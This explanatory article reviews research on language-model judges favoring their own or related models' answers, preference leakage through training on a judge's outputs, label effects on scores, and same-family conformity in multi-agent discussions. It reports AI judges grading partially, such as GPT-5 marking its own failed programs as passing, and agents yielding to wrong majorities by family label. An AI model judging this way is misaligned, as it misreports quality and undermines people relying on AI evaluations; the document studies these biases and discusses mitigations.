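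For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, with 51 percent correct compared with 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

Goel and colleagues call a judge's preference for models similar to itself affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer applicants like themselves. But a judge that only compared each answer with its own would produce the same pattern. A candidate's score would equal its observed agreement with the judge, which rises with similarity when accuracy is held fixed. Goel and colleagues also note that their result is a correlation. A causal test would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

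Repeated mistakes could also explain some of GPT-5's leniency toward its own programs in the study of rubrics. To check whether those programs were just harder to grade, the researchers sorted all programs into groups by how accurately twelve judges had graded them. In the three harder groups, GPT-5 was still 7 to 15 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the program was its own, compared with about 20 times overall. The easiest group showed no effect, possibly because none of GPT-5's programs in it failed a test. This check can't separate repeated mistakes from partiality.

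Shared wrong answers are a weaker explanation for the family preference that Awuni and colleagues found on open-ended requests, where an answer can lose without containing a mistake. They may not be the whole explanation on factual questions either, since Roytburg and colleagues found similar results when the substitutes gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

### Inherited taste

A model trained on another model's answers, often called a student, picks up some of that model's style, which the other model may reward when it judges. In their study of this preference leakage, Li and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data:

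- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because a developer built it by further training the other model or trained it on the other's output.
- They belong to the same family.

The students were copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, each trained on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers started from the base versions because the chat versions might already have learned from another company's model. The three source models then judged the students on two sets of open-ended requests.

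The preference leakage score compares what two judges give the same student. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$. The score for models 1 and 2 is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{11}-W_{12}}{W_{11}+W_{12}} + \frac{W_{22}-W_{21}}{W_{22}+W_{21}}\right)$$

If the students were equally good overall, the 23.6 percent score for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students would mean that each student had a win rate of about 62 percent under its own judge and about 38 percent under the other. The score compares different judges on the same answers, as the same-family lift does, so a student's general quality can't produce it.

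The other relationships gave lower scores:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3 |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3 |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8 |

To test inheritance, the researchers had a Mistral student write the training data for a second Mistral. The second model was not trained on the judge's own answers, yet the judge favored it almost as much as it favored a direct student. The low score for different series may partly reflect weaker judges, because a judge that chooses more randomly shows any preference less strongly.

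Copying the judge's writing seems to matter more than learning its preferences. Students trained on the source model's choices between other models' answers had a leakage score of only 5.2 percent. Giving students four sample answers in the prompt, with no further training, produced no leakage. When the researchers mixed the source model's answers with other data, the score rose with their share of the mixture, with no clear threshold below which the effect disappeared.

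Recognition is an unlikely cause, because the judges identified their students' answers no better than chance. However, a small text classifier identified which of the three source models had taught a student with 82.4 percent accuracy, so the answers contained traces of the teachers that the judges could not report. In a separate test, another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features. The score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, while the score for Llama and Gemini fell only from 18.8 to 14.6 percent.

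These experiments provide good evidence that a judge can favor an unrelated model trained on the judge's outputs, but they don't identify what the judge responds to. Li and colleagues did not measure likelihood, so the judges may have favored the inherited style because it was predictable. The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which appeared with both kinds of student, is also hard to interpret. Perhaps those two judges have similar preferences and rate each other's students about as highly as their own, in which case the score would not reveal the preference. In most of the experiments, each student learned from one source, whereas commercial models learn from many.

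### Models from different developers

Suppose one company trains its model (the student) on answers from another company's model (the teacher). All three explanations predict that the teacher, acting as a judge, will favor the student. They differ on which questions will show this favoritism and on whether the student, as a judge, will also favor the teacher.

| Explanation | Where the effect should be strongest | Would the student also favor its teacher? |
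|---|---|---|
| Familiar text | Answers whose wording resembles the teacher's | Yes, because training made the teacher's wording more predictable |
| Shared errors | Questions that both models get wrong | Yes, if the student learned the teacher's mistakes |
| Inherited taste | Open-ended requests, where style matters most | Only if the student also learned to reward the teacher's style |

Preference leakage was weakest on mathematical questions and stronger on writing, which fits inherited taste better than shared errors. Li and colleagues did not have the students judge their teachers, so the last column remains untested. The first two explanations also predict that two students of the same teacher will favor each other, even if the companies that built them have never used each other's models.

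A developer's name can therefore be a poor guide to how closely two models are related. Nothing in the second-generation Mistral's name connects it to OpenAI or Google, but the leakage score for this inheritance was more than twice the score for two models in the same series. The name can mislead even when the link is public, as with the DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B.

Whether two models share errors depends only partly on whether the same company made them. In the data that Kim and colleagues analyzed, having the same developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5 points. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link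 between them.

Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern among 130 models when they compared only models from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The errors models make as judges may converge in the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, with stronger correlations among the most accurate ones, including judges from different companies.

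Company and family names are still some evidence of how related two models are, since sharing a developer did increase agreement on errors and Awuni and colleagues found a positive lift in all four families. But a judge from another company may still be related to the model it judges in the ways that matter for these mechanisms. How often two models make the same mistakes and how easily each predicts the other's text are better evidence of relatedness.

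## What happens when the judge is told who wrote the answer?

Telling a judge who wrote an answer can change its verdict even when the text stays the same. Judges usually rate an answer higher when it is labeled as their own, but a model's reputation can also affect the verdict, either for or against the judge's own family. Experiments with labels therefore have to separate a judge's preference for its own work from the effect of the named model's reputation.

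### Selections without a writing style

In the story-constraint experiment by Chae and colleagues, each of the ten models made 30 selections. Every judge rated all 300 selections three times on originality, coherence, how much the parts depended on one another, and whether they made a story worth telling. Although no model had written the sentences, a simple classifier using only the choices correctly identified which model had made them for 50.7 percent of the selections.

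In the raw blind scores, some judges seem to strongly favor their own selections, while others seem to do the opposite. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the rest, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher, while Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 lower. But most other judges also rated Kimi's and GPT-5.5's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges but only 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. On every criterion, those two judges gave at least 81 percent of their ratings to two adjacent scores.

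Judges that give nearly constant scores can appear to favor their own selections, because the regression assumes that every judge scores weak selections lower. Suppose the other judges place a model's selections one point below average, and that model, as a judge, gives everything a 6. The regression predicts a 5 for its own selections and counts the extra point as self-preference, although the judge treated everyone alike. Leaving out such judges is therefore reasonable.

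The exclusion doesn't rule out that some judges favor their own selections. Chae and colleagues also ran an analysis of all ten judges that let the size of the effect differ between them. The average was still 0.18, but its 95 percent interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44. The effects of individual judges had a standard deviation of 0.41, so some judges may have favored their own selections considerably while others marked theirs down.

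### "Your own selection"

To test labels, Chae and colleagues built 40 pairs for each judge, matching one of its own selections with one by another model. Each judge had only 30 selections of its own, so some appeared in more than one pair. The judge had given both members of a pair nearly the same blind scores, within 0.25 points on average and within one point on each criterion. It then rated every selection under both labels, so each label was true half the time. These are the average scores:

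| Who made the selection | Labeled "your own selection" | Labeled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Changing the label moved the score by 0.42 or 0.43 points, while changing which model actually made the selection moved it by at most 0.02. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. The matching procedure made the effect of the real source small, so that small effect is not further evidence against blind self-preference. If a judge had overrated its own selections when blind, the procedure would have paired them with better selections by other models.

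On average, the ten judges gave scores 0.15 points higher than in blind judging when the label was "your own selection" and 0.28 points lower when it was "another language model". About two-thirds of the gap between the two labels therefore came from marking down work attributed to others. Claude Opus 4.7 instead raised scores for work labeled as its own and barely changed them for work attributed to another model.

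Part of that drop could be a penalty for AI authorship, since the second label also identifies the author as an AI. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), which Chae and colleagues cite, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah found that judges most preferred answers labeled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's, then an unknown author's. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that 13 models judging literary style favored text labeled as human more strongly than people did, even when the labels were simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". A judge's own selections are also AI work, but the phrase "your own selection" may not trigger the same penalty. A third label naming a human author would help show how much of the 0.4 points comes from that penalty.

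The label effect also appeared in a more realistic task. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, a separate model rewrote them in a uniform style, and the judges scored them on a 1-to-10 scale. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. The overall shift was about 2 percent of the scale's range, compared with 7 percent for the story selections. If judges simply favored proposals labeled as their own, the lower feasibility score would be hard to explain.

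### Reputation and self-favor

Chae and colleagues avoided model names because a name gives a judge more information than whether the work is its own. *BiasScope* (2026), for example, lists a bias in which a judge assesses identical content differently under a famous model's name than under an anonymous one. If a Claude judge scores a text higher once it carries the name "Claude", the judge may be favoring itself, or it may have learned from its training data that Claude writes well, which a judge other than Claude could also have learned.

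Let the shift be the change in judge $j$'s score when name $n$ appears on a fixed text. A simple model of it is

$$\text{shift}_{jn} = r_n + s_j\,[n = j]$$

where $r_n$ is the name's reputation, $s_j$ is the judge's self-favor, and the bracket equals 1 when the name is the judge's own and 0 otherwise. If all judges share the same view of a name, subtracting the other judges' shift for "Claude" from the Claude judge's shift leaves only self-favor. This is the same idea as the same-family lift, with a name in place of a text.

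*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* shows how much a model's reputation can contribute to apparent self-preference. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post for each of ten titles, then repeatedly chose the best post for every title. Without labels, Claude chose its own posts 46.7 percent of the time. With the correct names, the figure rose by 13.3 percentage points to 60 percent, which the paper describes as stronger self-preference. But the correct names also raised ChatGPT's votes for Claude's posts by about 11 points. If Claude's reputation raised its votes for itself by the same amount, self-favor accounts for only about 2 points of the increase.

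Gemini's results are consistent with this. It chose its own posts 45.3 percent of the time when they had no labels, 11.3 percent when they carried its own name and 51.4 percent when they carried Claude's. The rate at which Claude chose its own posts fell to 18.5 percent when they carried Gemini's name. A poor reputation for "Gemini" and a good one for "Claude" would explain all of these changes.

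These figures are less precise than they look. There were only ten titles, and each false-label condition changed all three names at once, so a post could gain votes because its new name helped it or because a rival post got a worse one. Votes for the best post also exaggerate small differences, since a slight advantage can win every vote. The names moved the quality ratings by at most 12 percentage points.

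Researchers can also study the effect of a model's reputation by never giving a judge its own answers. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) did this with seven judges and 58 questions. They report that naming the author raised some scores, such as those Llama 3.3 70B gave to an OpenAI model. However, only 3 of their 36 main comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

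### Giving the judge a different name

The subtraction doesn't work if judges differ in how much they favor the same name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) avoids this problem by using the same judge and changing which model the prompt says the judge is.

Lehr and colleagues' main test was word association. The prompt listed pleasant and unpleasant words and asked the model to write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o answered in its own favor for 98 percent of the words when compared with Gemini. Through the programming interface that researchers normally use, the figure was 53 percent, which is about chance. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o couldn't identify itself through the interface, which lacks the website's hidden instruction beginning "You are ChatGPT". When asked through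 the interface which version of Claude it was, GPT-4o answered Claude 2.0.

Adding one line that identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT brought its preference for GPT over Gemini back to 94 percent. When the line identified it as Gemini instead, it favored Gemini for 99.8 percent of the words. GPT-4o also favored OpenAI over Google for 98 percent of the words when identified as ChatGPT, but for only 10 percent when identified as Gemini. Of the label experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a model favors a developer, although it used company names rather than answers by sibling models.

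Reputation can't explain these reversals, because the names being compared stayed the same. The effect even appeared when the assigned identity was "Kingo", a fictional model with no reputation. But a forced choice between two names turns a slight, consistent preference into a score near 100 percent, so the word task is weak evidence of how much a judge would raise a grade.

Lehr and colleagues also had the models rate a job candidate who praised one model and dismissed another, security software built on one of the models, and a medical chatbot. The ratings were on a 7-point scale. Comparing the two assigned identities makes it possible to separate self-favor from the judge's standing opinion of the names. Suppose the judge rates the version linked to its real model higher by $r + s$ under its true identity and by $r - s$ under the rival's. Half the difference between the two gaps is then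 the self-favor $s$, and their average is the standing opinion $r$. This assumes that both identities have equally strong effects. For the comparisons between GPT and Gemini, the published averages give:

| Judge | Item rated | Gap under true identity | Gap under rival's identity | Self-favor | Standing opinion of its real model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Job candidate | 0.18 | −0.07 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
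| GPT-4o | Security software | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o | Medical chatbot | 0.15 | −0.55 | 0.35 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Job candidate | 0.06 | −0.18 | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Security software | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Medical chatbot | −0.06 | −0.33 | 0.14 | −0.19 |

Gemini's ratings of the medical chatbot show why the separation matters. Gemini favored itself by 0.14 points, but a somewhat larger preference for GPT hid this. Under its true identity, it rated the version built on Gemini slightly lower than the one built on GPT, so it seemed impartial. Its ratings under the other identity revealed the self-favor.

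Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not merely playing a role, because telling them to be "neutral and unbiased" barely reduced the effect. This is weak evidence, since a model could follow that instruction badly and still be playing the role. The distinction matters little in practice for a judge, because the ratings change either way. A more important limit is that the models rated things associated with a name, not answers written by a model. Assigning identities to the judges and putting different author names on identical answers would directly test self-favor in judging.

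### The name compared with the text

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) compares the two effects most directly. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored documents for writing quality from 0 to 10. The prompt included a filename such as "Document_from_Claude.md", and only the filename changed. In the first experiment, Popov wrote all four documents himself, so no judge could favor its own text. Each judge scored every document 152 times under each of six filenames.

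Gemini scored answers 0.05 points higher when they carried its own family's name than when they carried a rival's, while GPT scored them 0.04 lower and Claude 0.10 lower. Each difference mixes self-favor with the name's reputation. Averaging the three cancels any reputation the judges agree on, because each name's effect is added once as a judge's own and subtracted once, in total, as a rival's. The average is −0.03, so these judges showed no overall self-favor.

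That average combines very different results for different documents. Claude scored an answer to an exam question 0.75 points higher when it carried its own family's name than when it carried a rival's, but scored an excerpt from a book 0.56 points lower. The effect also depended on how the judge received the file. In a small check with the exam answer, Claude's name raised the score Claude gave when the filename was part of the prompt and lowered it when Claude opened an uploaded file. With only four documents, the many repetitions measure each judge's reaction to those documents precisely but provide little evidence about other writing.

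Popov's second experiment used 90 texts that the three models wrote from 30 briefs. He first estimated how much each judge favored its own family's texts when the filename named no author, by comparing each score with the score expected from the judge's severity and the writer's quality. He then compared the scores those same texts received under the family's own name and under the rivals' names.

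| Judge | Extra points for its family's texts, no author named | Extra points for its family's name over rivals' names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.55 | 0.16 |

The text affected every judge's scores more than the name did. On average, the judges gave their own family's texts 0.20 extra points when no author was named, and replacing a rival's name with their own family's added 0.06. Naming a human or an AI as the author had a more consistent effect, with all three judges scoring texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under an AI model's name than under a human name.

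Popov's prompt did not tell the judges which models they were. If they were as unsure of their identity as GPT-4o was, the Claude judge may not have connected the name "Claude" with itself. That could help explain why the names had so little effect, while Chae and colleagues' phrase "your own selection", which doesn't require a judge to know its name, moved scores by 0.4 points. Even for a judge that knows its identity, "Claude" could refer to the judge or to another Claude model.

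Naming the author can therefore add to a judge's favoritism toward its own text when the writing gives little sign of who wrote it. A name can also reduce favoritism if the named model has a poor reputation or the judge becomes more cautious, and in medicine showing the names did reduce it slightly. Hiding names removes both effects, but in Popov's second experiment the GPT and Gemini judges favored their own families' texts even when no author was named.

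## Do models yield more readily to peers of their own family?

Models yield more readily to peers labeled as members of their own family, even when the label is false. There is little sign of this without labels. The evidence on wrong answers comes from scripted peers, so it shows how models respond to family names, not to what related models write.

A model can change its answer in a discussion because a peer gave a good argument, because many peers agree, or because of who the peers are. To isolate the effect of the peers' identity, researchers change only their labels and keep their answers fixed.

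### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four came from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The tasks were a text version of a line-length test, four sets of science questions, a set of harder multiple-choice questions and three sets of logic puzzles.

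Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a new conversation, below the answers of seven "participants". All seven gave the same wrong letter, without reasons. The conformity rate is the share of these trials in which the model switched from its correct answer to that letter. This rate measures only harmful yielding, so the experiment can't show whether a model that resists wrong peers would also resist correct ones.

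In the neutral condition, the peers were identified only by number. In the family conditions, a Qwen model, for example, read in one sentence that it was taking part alongside other Qwen models and some GPT models, and it saw a label showing which kind each peer was. Some versions replaced one of the seven wrong answers with the correct one. The table gives the average conformity rate over all models and tasks, first when the models gave only a letter and then when they had to explain their reasoning before answering.

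| Peers | Letter only (%) | With written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven wrong, no labels | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Seven wrong from own family | 16.4 | 8.1 |
| Seven wrong from GPT | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Six wrong and one right, all from own family | 15.5 | 7.1 |
| Six wrong from own family, one right from GPT | 21.6 | 8.4 |
| Six wrong from GPT, one right from own family | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Six wrong and one right, all from GPT | 7.1 | 4.9 |

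Models conformed in 13.3 percent of trials without labels and 16.4 percent with same-family peers. Ten of the 12 models conformed more with same-family peers, but the overall rise is not statistically significant (p = 0.086), mainly because of Llama 3.2 3B. That model conformed in 40.8 percent of trials without labels, while no other model exceeded 16.9 percent, and it conformed less under every label. Without it, the rise is 4.4 points and significant (p = 0.002), though that p-value deserves some caution because the researchers singled out the model after seeing its results. The drop to 6.9 percent with GPT peers is significant with all 12 models included.

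The neutral condition is an imperfect baseline for both changes because its prompt lacks both the labels and the sentence about groups. Comparing the two family conditions avoids this problem because both prompts include that sentence. Models yielded 9.5 points more often to their own family than to GPT (95 percent interval 6.8 to 12.1). This is the clearest result of the experiment, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from trusting their own family and how much from discounting outsiders.

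The gap is small compared with the one measured in humans. Soffer and colleagues based their design on a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, in which people conformed in 58 percent of cases when the majority came from their own group and in 8 percent when it came from an opposing group.

### One correct peer, and written reasoning

A single dissenter makes it much easier for people to resist a wrong majority. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, one correct peer cut conformity from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent. One correct peer did not help the language models in this way. Without labels, their average conformity rate stayed almost the same, at 14.1 percent.

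When peers had family labels, a correct peer could make a model more likely to conform to a wrong majority. Conformity rose from 16.4 to 21.6 percent when a correct GPT peer replaced one of the wrong peers from the model's own family. It fell from 6.9 to 3.2 percent when a correct peer from the model's own family replaced one of the wrong GPT peers. When the correct peer and the majority had the same label, conformity did not change significantly.

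The model may have conformed more often because it actively avoided GPT's answer. Merely ignoring the GPT peer would have left its rate of conformity about the same. Alternatively, the odd label may have drawn attention to the division between families, which is less noticeable when all seven peers have the same label. Either way, in a system that mixes labeled models from several developers, a correct objection from an outsider could reinforce the error.

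Written reasoning halved conformity in the neutral condition and removed the harmful effect of the correct GPT peer. It also reduced models' preference for their own family but did not eliminate it. With reasoning and seven wrong peers, models yielded to their own family 8.1 percent of the time and to GPT 4.7 percent, a significant difference of 3.3 points (95 percent interval 1.5 to 5.1). They yielded to their own family 1.7 times as often as to GPT, compared with 2.4 times without reasoning. Soffer and colleagues conclude instead that reasoning neutralizes the preference, because neither rate differs significantly from the neutral 6.7 percent.

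### Family, GPT or any shared label?

Because the outside family was always GPT, the 9.5-point gap mixes the effect of a shared family with any difference in reputation between GPT and the other three families. If the models regard GPT as more capable than small open models, the gap would be smaller than the effect of a shared family alone. To separate the two effects, Llama models would also have to face peers labeled Qwen, and Qwen models peers labeled Llama.

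GPT's reputation may not be needed to produce such a gap, because models also conformed more to their own group when the groups were meaningless. Soffer and colleagues told each model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and labeled its peers Blue or Green. Conformity was 16.4 percent with a Blue majority and 4.2 percent with a Green one. This gap of 12.2 points is larger than the one for families, and swapping the colors changed the rates by less than one point.

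Another experiment in the same paper does separate reputation from membership. The researchers labeled some peers as having a safety credential and others as lacking it, and varied whether the model itself had the credential. The table gives the conformity rates, averaged over two wordings of the credential.

| The model's own status | Wrong majority has the credential (%) | Wrong majority lacks it (%) |
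|---|---|---|
| Has the credential | 23.5 | 2.9 |
| Lacks the credential | 18.9 | 11.8 |

Sharing the majority's status raised conformity by 4.6 points when the majority had the credential and by 8.9 points when it did not, an average of 6.8. The majority's credential raised conformity by an average of 13.9 points, whatever the model's own status. The models responded to both shared membership and reputation, but reputation had about twice the effect here. The family experiment can't separate these two effects because no model faced its own family as the outside group.

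### True, false and absent labels in live groups

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) replaced scripted peers with agents that exchanged messages. They formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five open-weight families (Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM). In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote, with a short message, to two peers of its choice.

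The groups did three kinds of tasks. In a leader election, they succeeded once one agent had at least three-quarters of the votes. In an exclusion game, they voted to remove one agent at a time until the group was small enough. In the third task, they elected a leader while discussing a difficult science question, and the leader's answer became the group's answer. None of the instructions gave agents a reason to support members of their own family.

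For each pair of agents, the researchers counted how often the recipient's next vote matched the vote it had received. They used a standard algorithm to find clusters of agents whose votes followed one another, then scored how closely the clusters matched the model families. The score is 0 if they match no better than chance and 1 if they match exactly.

They ran each task with no family labels, with true labels and with false ones. In the false-label condition, every agent received a wrong family name for itself and saw its peers' wrong names too. These are the scores for groups of 12 agents with equally large families:

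| Task | No labels, true families | True labels | False labels, announced families | False labels, true families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader election | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Exclusion game | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Science questions | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

When agents were given false family labels, their clusters followed the labels much more closely than the true families, even though the messages they read came from models of different families. A Qwen agent labeled Gemma, for example, tended to cluster with other agents labeled Gemma, whichever models they really were. Shared origin is therefore not necessary for this behavior, and the writing of related models did little to bring them together.

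As in the experiment with scripted peers, a shared label had an effect even when it carried no reputation, this time with colors as the labels. In the exclusion game with 12 agents in equal groups, the score for color groups was 0.67 when the colors matched the true families and 0.75 when the researchers shuffled them. With shuffled colors, the score for the true families was −0.01.

The clusters may reflect coordination rather than loyalty. No agent in a leader election is a better choice than another, so a family name is one of the few features that agents could use to coordinate their votes. But true labels made coordination harder. Leader elections with them took 38 to 46 percent more rounds and 76 to 86 percent more tokens than elections without labels, and the success rate was 4 to 15 percent lower, depending on group size.

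On the science questions, groups with true labels were about a tenth less likely to submit the correct answer. This is the most direct evidence that family labels can change the outcome when a group discusses a question with a right answer. However, the group's answer depended on electing a leader, so the effect could be smaller in discussions without an election.

### An agent's own answer against a peer's

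Many discussion prompts contain a different kind of identity label, which tells an agent which answer is its own. In *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), five agents answered a question, and each then saw its own answer and one peer's before answering again. All five were copies of the same model, so the experiment compares how an agent treats its own answer and a peer's. It can't show whether an agent prefers answers from its own model family to answers from another.

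The analysis uses only cases where the agent and its peer disagreed. Conformity is the probability that the agent switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the probability that it keeps its own. The two need not add up to 1, because the agent can also choose a third answer.

To separate the effect of the label from the agent's beliefs, Choi and colleagues assume that an agent starts with some amount of belief $\alpha_k$ in each possible answer $k$. It chooses an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. Reading the two answers adds a weight $w_{\text{self}}$ to its own and $w_{\text{peer}}$ to the peer's. If $A$ is the total after this update, then

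$$\Delta = \text{conformity} - \text{obstinacy} = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{self}})}{A}$$

Suppose an agent has 4 units of belief in its own answer, 3 in the peer's and 1 in all others combined. If it adds 3 units to each of the two answers, it keeps its own with probability 7/14, or 50 percent, and switches to the peer's with probability 6/14, or 43 percent. If it adds 1 unit to its own and 5 to the peer's, the probability of keeping falls to 36 percent and the probability of switching rises to 57 percent. The initial beliefs are the same in both cases, so the change comes entirely from how much weight the agent adds to each answer.

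Without labels, the agent shouldn't be able to give the two answers different weights because of who wrote them. The researchers therefore subtract the unlabeled gap from the labeled one:

$$\text{Identity Bias Coefficient} = \Delta_{\text{labeled}} - \Delta_{\text{unlabeled}} = \frac{w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{self}}}{A}$$

The labels push the agent toward its peer's answer when the coefficient is positive and toward its own when it is negative.

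Qwen2.5-32B shows the largest effect, on a set of medical exam questions:

| Prompt | Switches to the peer's answer (%) | Keeps its own answer (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 80.0 | 19.2 | 0.608 |
| Without labels | 51.2 | 48.8 | 0.024 |

The coefficient is 0.608 − 0.024 = 0.584. Because both answers came from copies of the same model, the peer's answer was on average no better than the agent's own. An agent that judged only the content would choose each about equally often, and without labels Qwen chose them almost equally often.

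Across five models and four sets of questions, the coefficient was positive in 18 of 20 cases. Both negative coefficients were for Mistral-7B, at −0.015 on the medical questions and −0.145 on grade-school mathematics.

The labels may not cause the whole effect, because the two prompts differ in other ways. The labeled prompt always puts the agent's own answer first and the peer's second, while the unlabeled prompt shuffles them. In the labeled prompt, any tendency to favor the last answer would therefore count as deference to the peer. That prompt also attributes the peer's answer to "other agents", then tells the agent to consider "these agents' opinions" and update its response. This wording encourages deference, which may be why the result is the opposite of the one in judging, where the label "your own selection" raised scores. A fairer comparison would shuffle the answers in both prompts.

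Some of the unlabeled gaps are also too large to ignore. The gap should be about zero when the two answers are interchangeable, but Llama 3.1 8B's was −0.157 on the medical questions. Its coefficient on those questions is 0.307, about twice its labeled gap of 0.151. The general direction of the results is more reliable than the individual values.

### Taking the labels out

Hiding who gave which answer makes agents yield less, which is useful only if they still accept good corrections. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, Choi and colleagues found that it reduced the rate at which agents abandoned a correct answer for a peer's wrong one by 64.3 percent. The rate at which they replaced a wrong answer with a peer's correct one fell by only 14.9 percent. In most of the other cases, harmful changes also fell by a larger percentage than helpful ones.

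The coefficient was higher in a second round of discussion than in the first, which is a reason to remove the labels from the start. The effect of group size is less clear. The paper's main text says the bias can compound as the number of peers grows, but in its experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the coefficient was lower with four disagreeing peers than with one.

Hiding identities could also hide expertise. To test this, the researchers gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different roles and asked them medical questions. Removing the labels reduced the rate at which agents adopted the doctor's answers from 52 to 35 percent, and the general assistant's from 64 to 43 percent, a drop of about a third in each case. But the "doctor" was the same model with a different prompt, so the result doesn't show what a group would lose by hiding the name of a model with more expertise.

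That drawback may be avoidable, because the system can use the names without showing them to the agents. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest that the program coordinating the discussion keep the family names, so that it can assign tasks and trace errors, but show the agents only information relevant to the task. Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting each agent's answer before it sees anyone else's, so that no peer can influence that first answer.

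### Real messages without labels

Even without labels, a model's writing might make it more persuasive to others in its family. A high rate of persuasion between two related models isn't enough to show this, since one may persuade every model and the other may be easy to persuade. A fair test has to adjust for both tendencies, much as Awuni and colleagues removed answer quality from the judges' scores, and then check whether related models still persuade each other unusually often.

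If a Qwen model persuades another Qwen model more often than it persuades a Llama model, the Qwen listener may just be easier to persuade. Suppose the first Qwen model changes the Qwen listener's answers 30 percent of the time and the Llama listener's 20 percent of the time, while a second Llama model changes them 22 and 12 percent of the time. The Qwen listener yields 10 points more often to both persuaders, so these rates give no evidence that models yield more readily to their own family.

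One measure by Del Giudice and colleagues comes close to this test. Just before an agent replied, they calculated the probability that its model assigned to each peer's actual vote. They subtracted the agent's average over all peers to remove its general openness, then compared the results for peers from its own family with those for peers from other families. When all families are equally large, averaging this comparison across families also removes differences in their general influence. A family that everyone follows raises the same-family score for its own agents and the other-family scores for everyone else, and these effects cancel in the average.

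Without family labels, the agents gave votes from their own family only a very small advantage. True labels increased that advantage, and false labels shifted it to the family named on the label. These results come from short messages and votes for a leader, and a long argument might give a related model more opportunity to persuade.

The agents assigned somewhat higher probability to text from their own family, with or without labels, but the difference was at most 0.07 in log probability per character. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 0.28 per token, compared with 0.69 for the longer answers that Awuni and colleagues studied. At this level, familiarity had little effect on whose vote an agent adopted.

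*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025) uses a design that could test this question with longer arguments. One model argues for or against a propagandistic statement, and a second model reports its beliefs before and after reading the argument. Both play characters with detailed backgrounds. The nine models include four sizes of Qwen 1.5 and two Phi models, which gives 14 pairings in which the persuader and listener are different models from the same family. They also include Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model built on Llama, so the design could help distinguish the effect of a shared developer from that of a shared lineage.

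Roy ranks the models as persuaders and as listeners. Those rankings reflect each model's general tendency to persuade or be persuaded, which has to be removed before comparing families, so they don't show whether models from the same family persuade each other unusually well. Roy measures persuasion with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which gives the size of a change in belief but not its direction. A listener whose agreement with a statement rises from 50 to 80 percent gets the same score as one whose agreement falls from 50 to 20 percent. A high score for two models from the same family could therefore mean that the listener rejected the argument.

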